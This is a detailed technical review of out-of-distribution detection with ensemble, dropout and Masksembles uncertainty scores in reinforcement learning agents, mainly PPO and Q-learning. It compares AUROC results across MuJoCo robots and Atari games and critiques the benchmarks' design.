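Dropout masks can't explain the deep ensemble's failure, because its networks have none. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, studied a closer case, using off-policy algorithms. They trained ensembles of ten agents with a shared replay buffer. Each agent collected a tenth of the data and learned from all of it. In most of 55 Atari games and on three of four simulated robots, individual agents did worse than an agent trained alone, even though network size and the amount of data were the same.

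To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on identical batches, with one agent acting in 90% of the episodes and the other in 10%. The agent that acted less did much worse, and only the share of the data it collected could explain the difference. This gap was about as large as the one between single agents and ensemble members, and games with a larger gap in one comparison tended to have a larger gap in the other.

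Voting or averaging often made up for the agents' weaker individual performance in these ensembles. Larger replay buffers helped on some robots but not consistently on Atari games. Using fewer agents or letting them share layers improved the individual agents but made them less diverse, so combining them helped less. Similarly, Masksembles, which shares weights, earns more reward than the deep ensemble.

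The curse of diversity can explain only part of the PPO ensemble's failure. Each PPO network had collected 25% of the data it trained on, compared with 10% in Lin and colleagues' ensembles, yet it failed more completely. Combining the networks didn't prevent the failure either. Unlike off-policy algorithms, PPO isn't designed to learn from other policies' steps, so the probability ratio and the advantage estimates probably account for much of the remaining drop in performance. Nobody has tested this directly on Bykovets and colleagues' agents.

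Lin and colleagues also found a way to improve the agents without having them share a network. Each agent's value network gets extra outputs that learn the other agents' value functions. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, this narrowed the agents' gap with a single agent from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. But this method trains the networks to represent similar things, and Lin and colleagues didn't test whether they still disagree in unfamiliar states.

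### Other on-policy algorithms

Bykovets and colleagues repeated their search on HalfCheetah with two other on-policy algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) has no limit like PPO's on how far an update can move the policy. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. Masksembles did better than the other multi-policy methods with both algorithms, but its results varied widely. All the multi-policy methods, including Masksembles, tended to do worse than the ordinary agent. Masksembles had no clear advantage in detecting unfamiliar states.

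A2C was more fragile, and its training could fail completely at high learning rates. The researchers suggest that the limits PPO and TRPO place on policy updates prevent some of the damage from other submodels' data. Hausknecht and Wagener's dropout experiments fit this explanation. With fresh masks, A2C earned essentially no reward on any of the three robots they tested, while PPO kept part of its reward. Clipping therefore seems to protect the policy from the worst updates, although it also blocks useful ones.

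### Policy ensembles that train well with PPO

The leader-follower scheme shows that several PPO policies can train together successfully. Singla and colleagues divided 24,576 simulated environments among six policies. When a policy learned from another policy's steps, they centred the clip range on the learning policy's own starting ratio. In the pillar example, submodel 2 would have a range of 0.4 to 0.6 instead of 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping would not block its first update from submodel 1's step. In the task with the arm and hand, the leader averaged 38.6 successes per episode, compared with 2.9 for ordinary PPO.

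Singla and colleagues also tried a version in which every policy learned from all the others. This version, the closest to the shared buffer, did significantly worse on all the tasks they tested. They suspect that the policies became too similar, so their data no longer complemented each other. Bykovets and colleagues instead blame policies that are too different. The two explanations are compatible, because differences between policies can disrupt the updates, while training on the same data gradually removes those differences.

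Shitanda and colleagues limit the KL divergence between the leader and followers by training each follower partly on the leader's steps. This raised the effective sample size for the cube task from 2% to between 76% and 94%, depending on the strength of the limit. The leader's average score on that task rose from 12,882 to 13,762, compared with 10,661 for ordinary PPO. On a harder task with two arms, it rose from 5.1 to 35.3 successes, but this gain is uncertain because Singla and colleagues reported 28.6 for their own method on the same task.

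Both methods are designed to increase reward, and neither study tested the detection of unfamiliar states. Training the followers on the leader's steps looks useful for detection, because it should make them agree in states the leader visits without forcing them to agree elsewhere. But the policies share most of one network, which may make them agree in unfamiliar states too. Shitanda and colleagues also reward followers for acting in ways that let a separate network identify them, which would encourage disagreement in familiar states.

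## How well did the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar states in PPO agents?

Masksembles separated familiar from unfamiliar states best on average in the only direct comparison of the three methods we found for PPO agents, by Bykovets and colleagues. Its AUROC averaged 0.77 over eight tasks, while dropout, DropConnect and the deep ensemble averaged between 0.56 and 0.64. Most of Masksembles' lead over dropout came from the four simulated robot tasks. The two methods were almost level in the four Atari games.

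### Making unfamiliar states

The robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker2d and Swimmer) run in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. To create unfamiliar states, the researchers changed a random selection of physical properties and let each trained agent act in the altered simulation. They drew gravity from 0.5 to 4 m/s², wind from 0 to 1 m/s and the friction coefficient from 0.1 to 50, and they enlarged the robots' legs or body segments by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Normal gravity is 9.8 m/s², so every value in that range makes gravity weaker, although the main text also mentions increases.

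The policy receives positions and speeds as inputs, but not gravity or friction, so a change in physics becomes visible only once the robot moves differently. The researchers therefore discarded the first ten states of each altered episode. Mild changes could leave many later states looking normal too, which limits how well any method can do. If a fifth of the states labelled unfamiliar were in effect familiar, a score that ranked all the others perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.9.

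For the games (Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Berzerk and Space Invaders), the unfamiliar states came from Atari-HEAD, a collection of recorded human play. The researchers used only advanced levels that their agents had never reached. Later levels of Ms. Pac-Man have different mazes, and later levels of Seaquest add an enemy ship above the water and change the colour of the fish. Because Ms. Pac-Man can start at a later level, the researchers could also confirm that their agents played very badly there.

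These recordings differ from the agents' own experience because they show advanced levels and because a human is playing. Human players move to parts of the screen that the agents avoid, and their on-screen scores are higher. The benchmark has no recordings of humans playing the first level, which would have shown how much of the uncertainty came from the player and how much from the level.

Bykovets and colleagues first altered the pixels in Seaquest. They replaced the image with a black or white frame, hid parts of it behind a fixed mask, or added noise of up to 50, 100 or 150 brightness levels. They then divided the average uncertainty on the altered images by the average in normal play. Uncertainty was noticeably higher than normal overall, but they concluded from the results for blank frames and heavy noise that the scores were not necessarily reliable. They also decided that noise did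 not represent well the unfamiliar situations an agent might meet in a game, and switched to advanced levels.

### The results on eight tasks

Every method used four submodels, or four passes for dropout and DropConnect. The familiar states came from running each trained agent in its normal environment. These are the AUROC values for value uncertainty, the spread of the submodels' reward estimates:

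| Task | Masksembles | MC dropout | MC DropConnect | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Ant | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Walker2d | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Swimmer | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Berzerk | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
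| Average | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

And these are the values for policy uncertainty, the spread of their action outputs:

| Task | Masksembles | MC dropout | MC DropConnect | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Ant | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Walker2d | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Swimmer | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Seaquest | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
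| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Berzerk | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Space Invaders | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Masksembles leads outright in eight of the 16 rows for individual tasks, three of them by 0.02 or less. The deep ensemble leads on Walker2d with both scores, on Swimmer with value uncertainty and on HalfCheetah with policy uncertainty. Dropout leads on Ms. Pac-Man with value uncertainty and on Seaquest with policy uncertainty, both times by a wide margin.

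The high average for Masksembles comes more from consistency than from outstanding results. Apart from Space Invaders, its lowest AUROC is 0.70. It has no values below 0.5, while the other three methods have 13 between them. Still, an average of 0.77 means that the familiar state gets the higher score in nearly a quarter of random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar state.

No method did well on Space Invaders, where the values range from 0.47 to 0.60, possibly because later waves of invaders look much like the first and the recordings may contain little that is new to the agent. If so, the low scores are due more to the test than to the methods. But the agents did not reach those waves, and an alarm would have missed most of them.

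### More confident in the wrong place

On Ant, dropout's value uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.31, so when a familiar state was paired at random with an unfamiliar one, the familiar state had the higher uncertainty 69% of the time. Bykovets and colleagues note that swapping the labels would make this result look normal. They warn that such a detector is particularly dangerous because the agent seems more confident in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones.

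Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar states follow bell curves of equal width, and an alarm's threshold is set so that 5% of familiar states trigger it. By a rough calculation, only about 1% of unfamiliar states would trigger the alarm at an AUROC of 0.31, compared with about 36% at the 0.82 that Masksembles reached on the same robot.

As with the deep ensemble, reversing the score afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because it would lower dropout's AUROC on Swimmer from 0.87 to 0.13. On Walker2d, dropout's value uncertainty has an AUROC of 0.40 and its policy uncertainty has one of 0.68, so the direction can differ even between two scores from one method on one robot.

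### The search over settings

The main comparison used settings tuned for ordinary PPO, which might have suited one method better than another. The search tested 190 configurations for each method on each robot to look for better settings. It optimized both reward and AUROC, because better detection is of little use if the robot can no longer walk. A configuration is *Pareto optimal* if no other configuration does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

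Masksembles had more configurations than the other methods that both earned good rewards and detected unfamiliar states well. Fewer dropout and DropConnect agents earned good rewards, and their detection was noticeably worse. The deep ensembles rarely learned good policies, though some detected unfamiliar states well. Bykovets and colleagues plotted the individual runs without giving averages or counts, so the size of Masksembles' advantage is hard to estimate.

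The noisy observations in this search were also an easier test than altered physics. The noise was uniform, with a magnitude of twice each input's standard deviation. HalfCheetah's policy receives 17 inputs. If these were independent and normally distributed, and the noise ranged from −2 to +2 standard deviations, adding up the inputs' squared distances from their averages would give an AUROC of about 0.95 without a neural network. Real inputs depend on each other, so this figure is only a rough guide.

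The researchers chose noise because it made thousands of runs practical, and they describe the search as a supplement to the main benchmark. But they had rejected noise as unrepresentative for Atari images, and the same objection applies to robots. The search is good evidence that Masksembles is less sensitive to its settings, but weaker evidence that a well-tuned Masksembles agent would detect low gravity sooner than a well-tuned dropout agent.

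### Deep ensembles did not get a fair test

None of the deep ensembles with a shared buffer learned to perform well, and Bykovets and colleagues warn that the detection results for such poor policies may be invalid.

The ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.97 on Walker2d, which the researchers attribute to a collapsed policy that produced very little variation in its familiar states. If a robot falls in almost the same way every time, its familiar states are nearly identical, and almost any change to the body or the physics will stand out. A working robot passes through many more states, which makes unfamiliar ones harder to detect. Without Walker2d, the ensemble's average AUROC falls from 0.61 to 0.56 for value uncertainty and from 0.63 to 0.57 for policy uncertainty, while both Masksembles averages stay at 0.77.

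The separately trained ensembles offer a partial check, because some of their policies performed well individually. Their AUROC values are mostly worse than those of the ensembles that shared a buffer:

| Task | Value, separate training | Value, shared buffer | Policy, separate training | Policy, shared buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Swimmer | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
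| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

All four results for value uncertainty with separate training are well below 0.5. This may be partly because each critic estimates the future reward of its own policy. If one policy would earn 60 points from a certain state and another 40, their critics should disagree by 20 even if both are exactly right. Such differences between policies add disagreement in familiar states but may not add any in unfamiliar ones.

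On Swimmer, the labels may also be a problem. If the researchers collected the familiar states by running the combined agent, as their general method suggests, these states show a robot that barely moves because its four policies work against each other. Each policy had trained mostly on swimming, so the states labelled familiar may have been unfamiliar to all four. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that separately trained PPO policies make poor detectors.

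### Each robot took its own test

In the robot tasks, each agent generated its own unfamiliar states by acting in the altered world. In weak gravity, for example, one agent might fall over at once and produce states of a robot lying on the floor, while a better agent may keep moving in long, unusual hops. The two methods are then scored on different states, so a difference in AUROC may come from the agents' behaviour rather than the quality of their uncertainty scores.

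The games come closer to a common test, because the unfamiliar states are human recordings that don't depend on the agent. Averaging the robots and the games separately gives a different picture from the overall averages:

| Method | Robots, value | Robots, policy | Games, value | Games, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masksembles | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| MC dropout | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
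| MC DropConnect | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Masksembles beat dropout by only 0.01 and 0.03 in the games, but by about 0.3 and 0.25 on the robots. The dropout agents also performed much better in the games, averaging 89% of the ordinary agent's reward, compared with 45% on the robots. Masksembles agents averaged about 86% on both.

The two methods detected unfamiliar states about equally well when their agents were similarly capable and were tested on the same recordings. This suggests that dropout's problem on the robots may be training a good policy rather than measuring uncertainty. It isn't proof, because robots and games differ in many other ways, and dropout's value uncertainty did well on Swimmer despite a poor policy. Dropout's results also varied more in the games, ranging from 0.57 to 0.93 for value uncertainty.

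Giving every method the same robot states would not fully solve the problem, because another agent's states can be unfamiliar even under normal physics. One could record a single agent in both the normal and the altered world and compare each method's scores on the two recordings. High scores on both would mean that the scores reflected the other agent's behaviour and not the physics.

Timing could distort the robot results too. According to the main text, the unfamiliar states came from the first 100 steps of each altered episode, while familiar episodes can last 1,000 steps. Value uncertainty on Ant is high when the robot drops to the floor at the start, and weak gravity would prolong the fall. Part of the AUROC of 0.82 could therefore reflect early steps and time in the air. Such an effect can be large: the performance of Mittag and colleagues' lunar landing detector fell almost to chance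 when they compared equal time steps.

The extra width that Masksembles had on HalfCheetah matters less. Even with it, Masksembles led the second-best method there by only 0.02 for value uncertainty and trailed the deep ensemble for policy uncertainty. Without HalfCheetah, the average lead of Masksembles over dropout falls from 0.16 to 0.13 for value uncertainty and from 0.14 to 0.11 for policy uncertainty.

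### How precise are the figures?

Bykovets and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the AUROC values. They averaged the rewards over three training runs but don't say how many runs the detection results cover. Their descriptions of the sampling also conflict. According to the main text, they drew 50 altered configurations of each robot and ran the agent for 100 steps in each, which makes 5,000 states. According to the appendix, they drew five configurations, ran up to 500 steps per episode and collected about 2,000 states. The appendix also describes the policies as "trained and executed" in the altered environments. This is probably a slip, because training there would make the states familiar.

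The precision of an AUROC depends more on the number of configurations than on the number of states, because successive steps of one robot in one altered world are very similar. For an AUROC of 0.76, a standard approximation gives a standard error below 0.01 if there are 2,000 independent states of each kind. If all the unfamiliar states from one configuration counted as a single observation, the standard error would be about 0.04 with 50 configurations and 0.13 with five. The true figure is probably in between, before including variation between training runs. A gap of 0.02 between methods on a single task is therefore not good evidence that one is better.

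The variation across tasks gives a rough idea of how reliable the averages are. These are the average leads of Masksembles, with standard errors calculated from the eight differences:

| Compared with | Lead in value uncertainty | Lead in policy uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.16 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.07 |
| MC DropConnect | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.21 ± 0.05 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.15 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.09 |

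Only the lead over DropConnect is clear by this measure. The leads over dropout and the deep ensemble are about as large, but they vary so much from task to task that eight tasks aren't enough to establish them firmly. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of those one might care about, but the four MuJoCo robots and four Atari games weren't a random sample.

### Code and replications

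The benchmark provides a reasonable basis for trying Masksembles first when adding an uncertainty score to an existing PPO agent. It was the only method whose uncertainty scores tended to be higher for unfamiliar states than for familiar ones on every task, and it avoided the severe loss of reward that the other methods suffered on the robots. The evidence that it detects unfamiliar states better than an equally capable dropout agent is weak, and the benchmark provides almost no evidence about how a deep ensemble of capable PPO policies would perform.

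Repeating the experiment would take some guesswork. Bykovets and colleagues promise open-source code, but a search found no repository. The listed settings include the number of masks but not the scale $S$ or the dropout rate, so it isn't clear how much the Masksembles submodels overlapped in the main comparison. The preprint record has one version, from 7 October 2022, and no journal reference. Searches found no peer-reviewed version or independent replication.

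Some later work tests similar changes without building on this benchmark. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) also alters the physics of Ant and three simpler environments. It adapts its tests from four earlier studies, none by Bykovets and colleagues. It uses an agent trained with an advantage actor-critic method and a detector that estimates how the environment moves from one state to the next.

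## Do experiments outside PPO rank the methods the same way?

The rankings agree only in part. In the PPO benchmark, Masksembles had the best average, and deep ensembles detected unfamiliar states about as well as dropout. In most experiments with other kinds of agent, ensembles did better than dropout, sometimes by a wide margin. But none of those detection experiments included Masksembles, so they can't confirm its lead.

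### Ten heads against dropout

Several of these experiments use Q-learning, in which a network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning has no separate policy network, so the uncertainty score is the spread of the submodels' Q-values.

*Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) compared dropout with bootstrapped value networks. Each bootstrapped network had ten output layers, or heads, on top of two shared hidden layers of 64 units. Each head skipped a random 30% of the training steps in one version and none in another. The researchers also tried adding the output of a network with fixed random weights. The heads can learn to cancel this output in the states they train on, but nothing trains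 them to cancel it elsewhere. The dropout network learned its dropout rates and made 40 or 80 passes per state.

One test environment was a 12-by-4 grid based on a design from the group's 2019 paper on the same subject. During training, the agent started in one of the five leftmost columns and had to reach a goal in one of the five rightmost. The researchers then moved the starting area right and the goal area left, one column at a time, until the two had swapped sides. The other environment was a lunar landing simulator. The landing pad was in the upper left during training, and the researchers then moved it step by step towards the lower right.

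The alarm went off when the variance of the outputs exceeded its average in familiar states by more than one standard deviation. Sedlmeier and colleagues graded it by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states that set off the alarm. The bootstrapped networks' F1 scores rose as the environment differed more from the training environment, and reached 0.903 for the most distant landing pads. Dropout's scores varied widely and showed no relation to the size of the change, and increasing the number of passes from 40 to 80 helped only a little.

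F1 scores aren't comparable with AUROC values. If half the states are unfamiliar, a detector that flags every state has an F1 score of 0.67. The labels are also rough. After the first shift in the grid, four of the five goal columns are ones the agent trained with, so many states labelled unfamiliar are not new to it. From the fifth shift onwards, none of the columns are ones it trained with. Any working detector should therefore improve along the series, so dropout's lack of a trend counts against it.

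The dropout agents also learned both tasks, so weak training doesn't explain their poor detection here. It could have in the PPO benchmark, where dropout detected unfamiliar states poorly mainly on the robots, and its policies there were poor too. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that dropout's submodels have less capacity and too little diversity, an explanation taken from work on image classifiers. If the learned dropout rates became very small, the passes would have been nearly identical however many there were.

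### Changed physics and corrupted images

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested dropout, DropConnect and ensembles on three tasks: CartPole, where a cart balances a pole; Pendulum, where a motor swings a pendulum upright; and the video game Pong. They trained deep Q-networks (DQN), the standard neural-network form of Q-learning, on CartPole and Pong. Pendulum has continuous actions, so there they used DDPG, an actor-critic method that, like DQN, learns from a replay buffer. They altered gravity, masses, lengths and forces in CartPole and Pendulum, corrupted the images in Pong, and kept the altered versions in which the trained agent failed.

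They conclude that ensembles work best overall, but the CartPole evidence is thin. Ensembles reached an AUROC of 0.993 and DropConnect 0.992, each the best of five trials. Only one altered version of CartPole, with a pole four times the normal length, has results for both methods. Averaged over the five trials, ensembles scored 0.883 on it and DropConnect 0.880, which is effectively a tie. Dropout averaged about 0.70, but on other alterations, so its lower score could be partly due to harder tests.

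On Pong both methods faced the same corrupted images. The researchers did not test dropout on this game. These are the best AUROC values, with the milder corruption first in each cell:

| Corruption | MC DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.699, 0.749, 0.828 | 0.647, 0.735, 0.831 |
| Random black and white pixels | 0.712, 0.775, 0.822 | 0.656, 0.769, 0.836 |
| Motion blur | 0.707, 0.682, 0.685 | 0.910, 0.861, 0.841 |
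| Pixelation | 0.606, 0.565 | 0.823, 0.634 |

With noise, DropConnect is slightly ahead in the milder cases and level in the strongest. With blur and pixelation, the ensemble is far ahead in every case except the strongest pixelation. A test using only noise would therefore have ranked the methods differently from one using only blur. The ensemble was also worse at detecting heavier blur and coarser pixels than milder versions of each, so disagreement doesn't always grow with the damage to the image.

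On Pendulum the order was reversed, but the ensemble was tested on different alterations from the other two methods. Dropout averaged between 0.61 and 0.68, and DropConnect between 0.59 and 0.64, on a longer pendulum, a heavier one and stronger gravity. The ensemble scored only 0.57 and 0.60 on a shorter and a lighter pendulum. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro suspect that the learning algorithm matters, since scores were generally lower with DDPG than with DQN, and say that this needs more experiments.

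### Masksembles in a Q-learning agent

Charpentier and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, set out how epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should behave during training and testing, and applied these criteria to several methods, including dropout, ensembles and evidential networks (which estimate uncertainty in a single pass). Singh and colleagues cite this work as part of their evidence that dropout does worse than deep ensembles, and they give dropout's weaker performance as a reason to use Masksembles in MASURE.

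MASURE's network is a DQN with four masks and $S = 2$. The method uses the mean $\hat Q$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the submodels' estimates of $Q(s,a)$. Ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate by $\alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the gap between the estimate and its target. MASURE takes a smaller step where the submodels disagree:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat Q(s,a) + \frac{\alpha\,\delta}{1+\sigma^2(s,a)}$$

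Suppose the submodels estimate 8, 10, 10 and 12, the target is 16 and the learning rate is 0.1. The mean is 10, so an ordinary update would add 0.6. The variance is 2, so MASURE adds 0.2.

Singh and colleagues like this rule because it has no settings to tune, but the scale of the rewards is effectively a setting. If every reward were ten times as large, the variance would be 200, and the rule would divide the step by 201 instead of 3.

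They compared its cost with that of two DQN variants that use deep ensembles of five networks:

| Agent | Submodels | Weights | Operations to choose an action | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1 | 5,000 | 9,860 | 24,640 |
| SunriseDQN | 5 | 24,980 | 49,280 | 123,200 |
| IV-DQN | 5 | 26,280 | 51,840 | 129,600 |
| MASURE | 4 | 6,020 | 36,690 | 91,720 |

As with image classifiers, Masksembles saves much more memory than computation. MASURE stores about a quarter as many weights as SunriseDQN, but choosing an action takes only 26% fewer operations. Most of that 26% comes from having four submodels instead of five, since four networks of SunriseDQN's size would need about 39,400 operations, only 7% more than MASURE.

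The experiments test whether an agent can keep learning when its observations become unreliable. After 100 normal episodes, heavy noise corrupts the observations in 500-step bursts, at least 20,000 steps apart. Averaged over eight runs, MASURE earned more reward than every other agent on CartPole and on the lunar lander. On MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and gets little feedback until it succeeds, an agent with bootstrapped heads did best. Singh and colleagues attribute this to MASURE's update rule, which slows learning where the submodels disagree, because they disagree most along unexplored paths.

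They also used MASURE to predict which insurance customers would cancel a policy. Its balanced accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 63.5% for an ordinary DQN. The results varied by 1.8 and 1.2 percentage points respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

These results don't measure detection, because Singh and colleagues report no AUROC and don't compare disagreement during the bursts with disagreement in normal play. An agent could gain from smaller updates even if its uncertainty score tracked noise poorly. Their unfinished ablation is also meant to separate the effect of the masks from that of the update rule.

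### Critics that learn to disagree

Engineers often train robots in many versions of a simulator, with different masses or amounts of friction, in the hope that the real world will fall within the range. This is called domain randomization. It is hard to know how wide the range should be, and testing the policy on the real robot can be dangerous. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between critics to decide whether the range is wide enough.

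The UARL method needs a few recordings of the real robot running a safe default policy. If the critics disagree too much about these recordings, UARL widens the range of simulations, continues training and checks again. Otherwise it accepts the trained policy for use.

The critics learn from two sets of data, one from the normal simulator and one from a slightly altered simulator. On the normal data, each critic $Q_i$ learns to match its usual target $y_i$, the reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next state. On the altered data, an additional loss pushes it away from that target:

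$$\exp\left(-\frac{(Q_i(s,a)-y_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\right)$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the value Danesh and colleagues chose, this loss is 1 when the critic matches its target and about 0.01 when it is off by 0.03, so a tiny error is enough to make the loss small. The loss has no term comparing the critics with each other. They could all drift the same way and still agree, so the method relies on different starting weights to make them diverge.

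On Ant, the researchers increased the body's mass in stages and plotted the critics' variance for UARL and four other methods that learn from fixed data. UARL consistently separated familiar masses from unfamiliar ones, while PBRL and RORL did not distinguish them. EDAC, which trains its critics to have different gradients, separated them well after one round of further training but rarely after the next, and DARL did so only before any further training. UARL had an advantage because its training had already included examples of changed mass from an altered simulator. The test therefore doesn't measure how UARL would respond to a kind of change absent from its training.

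Danesh and colleagues probably misstate their threshold in one place, where they give it as the 5th percentile of the variance in familiar runs. That would flag 95% of those runs. Elsewhere they describe a 95% limit, which makes more sense.

The method was also tested on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the body failed the check. After further training with up to 3 kg, it passed, and the robot then walked on concrete, carpet and terrazzo with a 3 kg load without failing. The main experiment didn't run the rejected policy on the real robot, so it doesn't show whether the rejection prevented a failure. On Ant, the critics' variance fell as the policy's reward in the target environment rose, but more training could have caused both changes, since they happened over the same three rounds.

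Danesh and colleagues offer a proof that any change in the physics must change the true value of some action by at least a proportional amount. The proof uses an upper bound as though it were a lower bound, and the claim is false in general. If a lamp in the room starts to flicker differently and neither the robot's movement nor its reward depends on the lamp, no value changes. Another of their results is sound and more useful. If the critics' average estimate is $\mu$, their variance is $\sigma^2$ and the true value is $Q^*$, their average squared error is

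$$\sigma^2 + (\mu - Q^*)^2$$

High variance therefore guarantees large errors, but errors can also be large when variance is low. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that agreement alone can't prove that an environment is familiar.

### An ensemble from one trained network

Training several policies together caused most of the trouble in PPO. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) avoids this by training a single network and making the submodels afterwards. To make each submodel, the method copies the network, randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer so that its outputs on a sample of familiar inputs stay as close as possible to the original layer's.

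Suppose a hidden unit's output equals the robot's speed, and the next layer multiplies it by 2. In every familiar state the robot is upright, so its tilt is 0. In one copy of the network, the unit instead outputs 1.25 × speed + 0.5 × tilt, and in another it outputs 0.8 × speed − 0.4 × tilt. Refitting on familiar states changes the next layer's weight from 2 to 1.6 in the first copy and to 2.5 in the second.

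| State | Original | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 3, tilt 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed 3, tilt 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |

Refitting cancels the random change's effect on speed, because that effect appears in the familiar states, but it can't cancel the effect of tilt, which never appears in them.

Quint tested the method on networks that predict a robot's next state, not on policies. Eleven simulated robot tasks supplied familiar data from expert policies and unfamiliar data from random actions. The score was the total predicted variance, which includes each submodel's own estimate of noise as well as their disagreement. These are the results for the four robots that also appear in the PPO benchmark, with averages over all eleven tasks:

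| Task | Perturb and Correct | Deep ensemble | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.986 | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| Ant | 0.993 | 0.579 | 0.379 |
| Walker2d | 0.991 | 0.972 | 0.945 |
| Swimmer | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The deep ensemble beat dropout on seven tasks and lost on four, so its advantage is modest. The comparison with Perturb and Correct is less fair, because that method used 50 submodels and the deep ensemble used only five. More submodels give a less noisy score, but noise alone is very unlikely to explain the gap on Ant. Perturb and Correct's results can also be fragile. On Humanoid, its AUROC was 0.837 in the main comparison but 0.343 in a separate study with a different protocol.

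Making 50 submodels took less than two seconds after the original network had finished training. Training 50 separate networks would have taken 47 to 62 times as long overall. Both kinds of ensemble still need 50 passes when in use.

Quint doesn't apply the method to a policy, but it would suit PPO because an ordinary agent could train alone and the copies would all inherit its behavior, so nearly all of them should pass the pillar on the same side. It is an open question whether they would also disagree usefully in unfamiliar states.

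### Does replay explain the difference?

Replay data removes one of the main obstacles to training an ensemble with PPO. Suppose one member goes left, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. In Q-learning, any member can use this step to train its estimate for going left, with the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The target doesn't depend on how likely either member was to go left, so there is no probability ratio for PPO's clipping to act on. Nor does it depend on what the acting member did next. The old states in a large buffer also give the members more situations in which to learn to agree.

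This probably explains much of why ensembles learn to act competently with Q-learning but not with PPO. It is only a partial remedy, since Lin and colleagues found that members of replay-based ensembles still tend to do worse than an agent trained alone.

Replay explains the detection results less well. The ensemble did worst on Pendulum, where the agent used a replay buffer. The critics of PBRL and RORL learned from fixed data that they could share safely, but their disagreement still detected unfamiliar masses poorly. Dropout failed as a detector in Sedlmeier and colleagues' Q-learning agents, even though the agents had learned their tasks. Sharing data safely seems to help an ensemble learn well enough that its disagreement could be informative, but it doesn't ensure that the members disagree most on unfamiliar states.

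Other explanations are possible. The ten heads in the gridworld share both hidden layers, and the shared weights may have kept them similar, as they seem to do for Masksembles in PPO. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro describe their ensembles only as several instances of a model with different starting weights. If each instance had its own buffer, their results are not evidence about the effect of sharing data. Most of the Q-learning tasks are also much simpler than controlling Ant.

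A direct test would be to train the same four networks on Ant with PPO and again with an off-policy method such as SAC, then score both ensembles on the same recorded states. None of these studies changed only the learning algorithm. Bykovets and colleagues came closest when they replaced PPO with A2C and TRPO, but both are also on-policy.

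## Why can submodels agree on a state they have never seen?

Disagreement can stay low in an unfamiliar state even if every submodel has learned its task well. Submodels trained in the same way on the same data may extrapolate in the same way. The environment can also change while each state still looks ordinary, so the policy receives no unusual input. A further weakness of Monte Carlo dropout is that the spread across its passes depends partly on the dropout rate.

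### Shared extrapolation

Suppose five value networks are trained on data from a walking robot that never moves faster than 3 m/s, and the future reward in that data is always twice the speed. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The function such a network computes is made of straight pieces, and the last piece often continues beyond the training data. If the robot runs down a ramp at 10 m/s, all five networks may therefore extend the same line and predict a future reward of about 20, even though the robot is about to fall.

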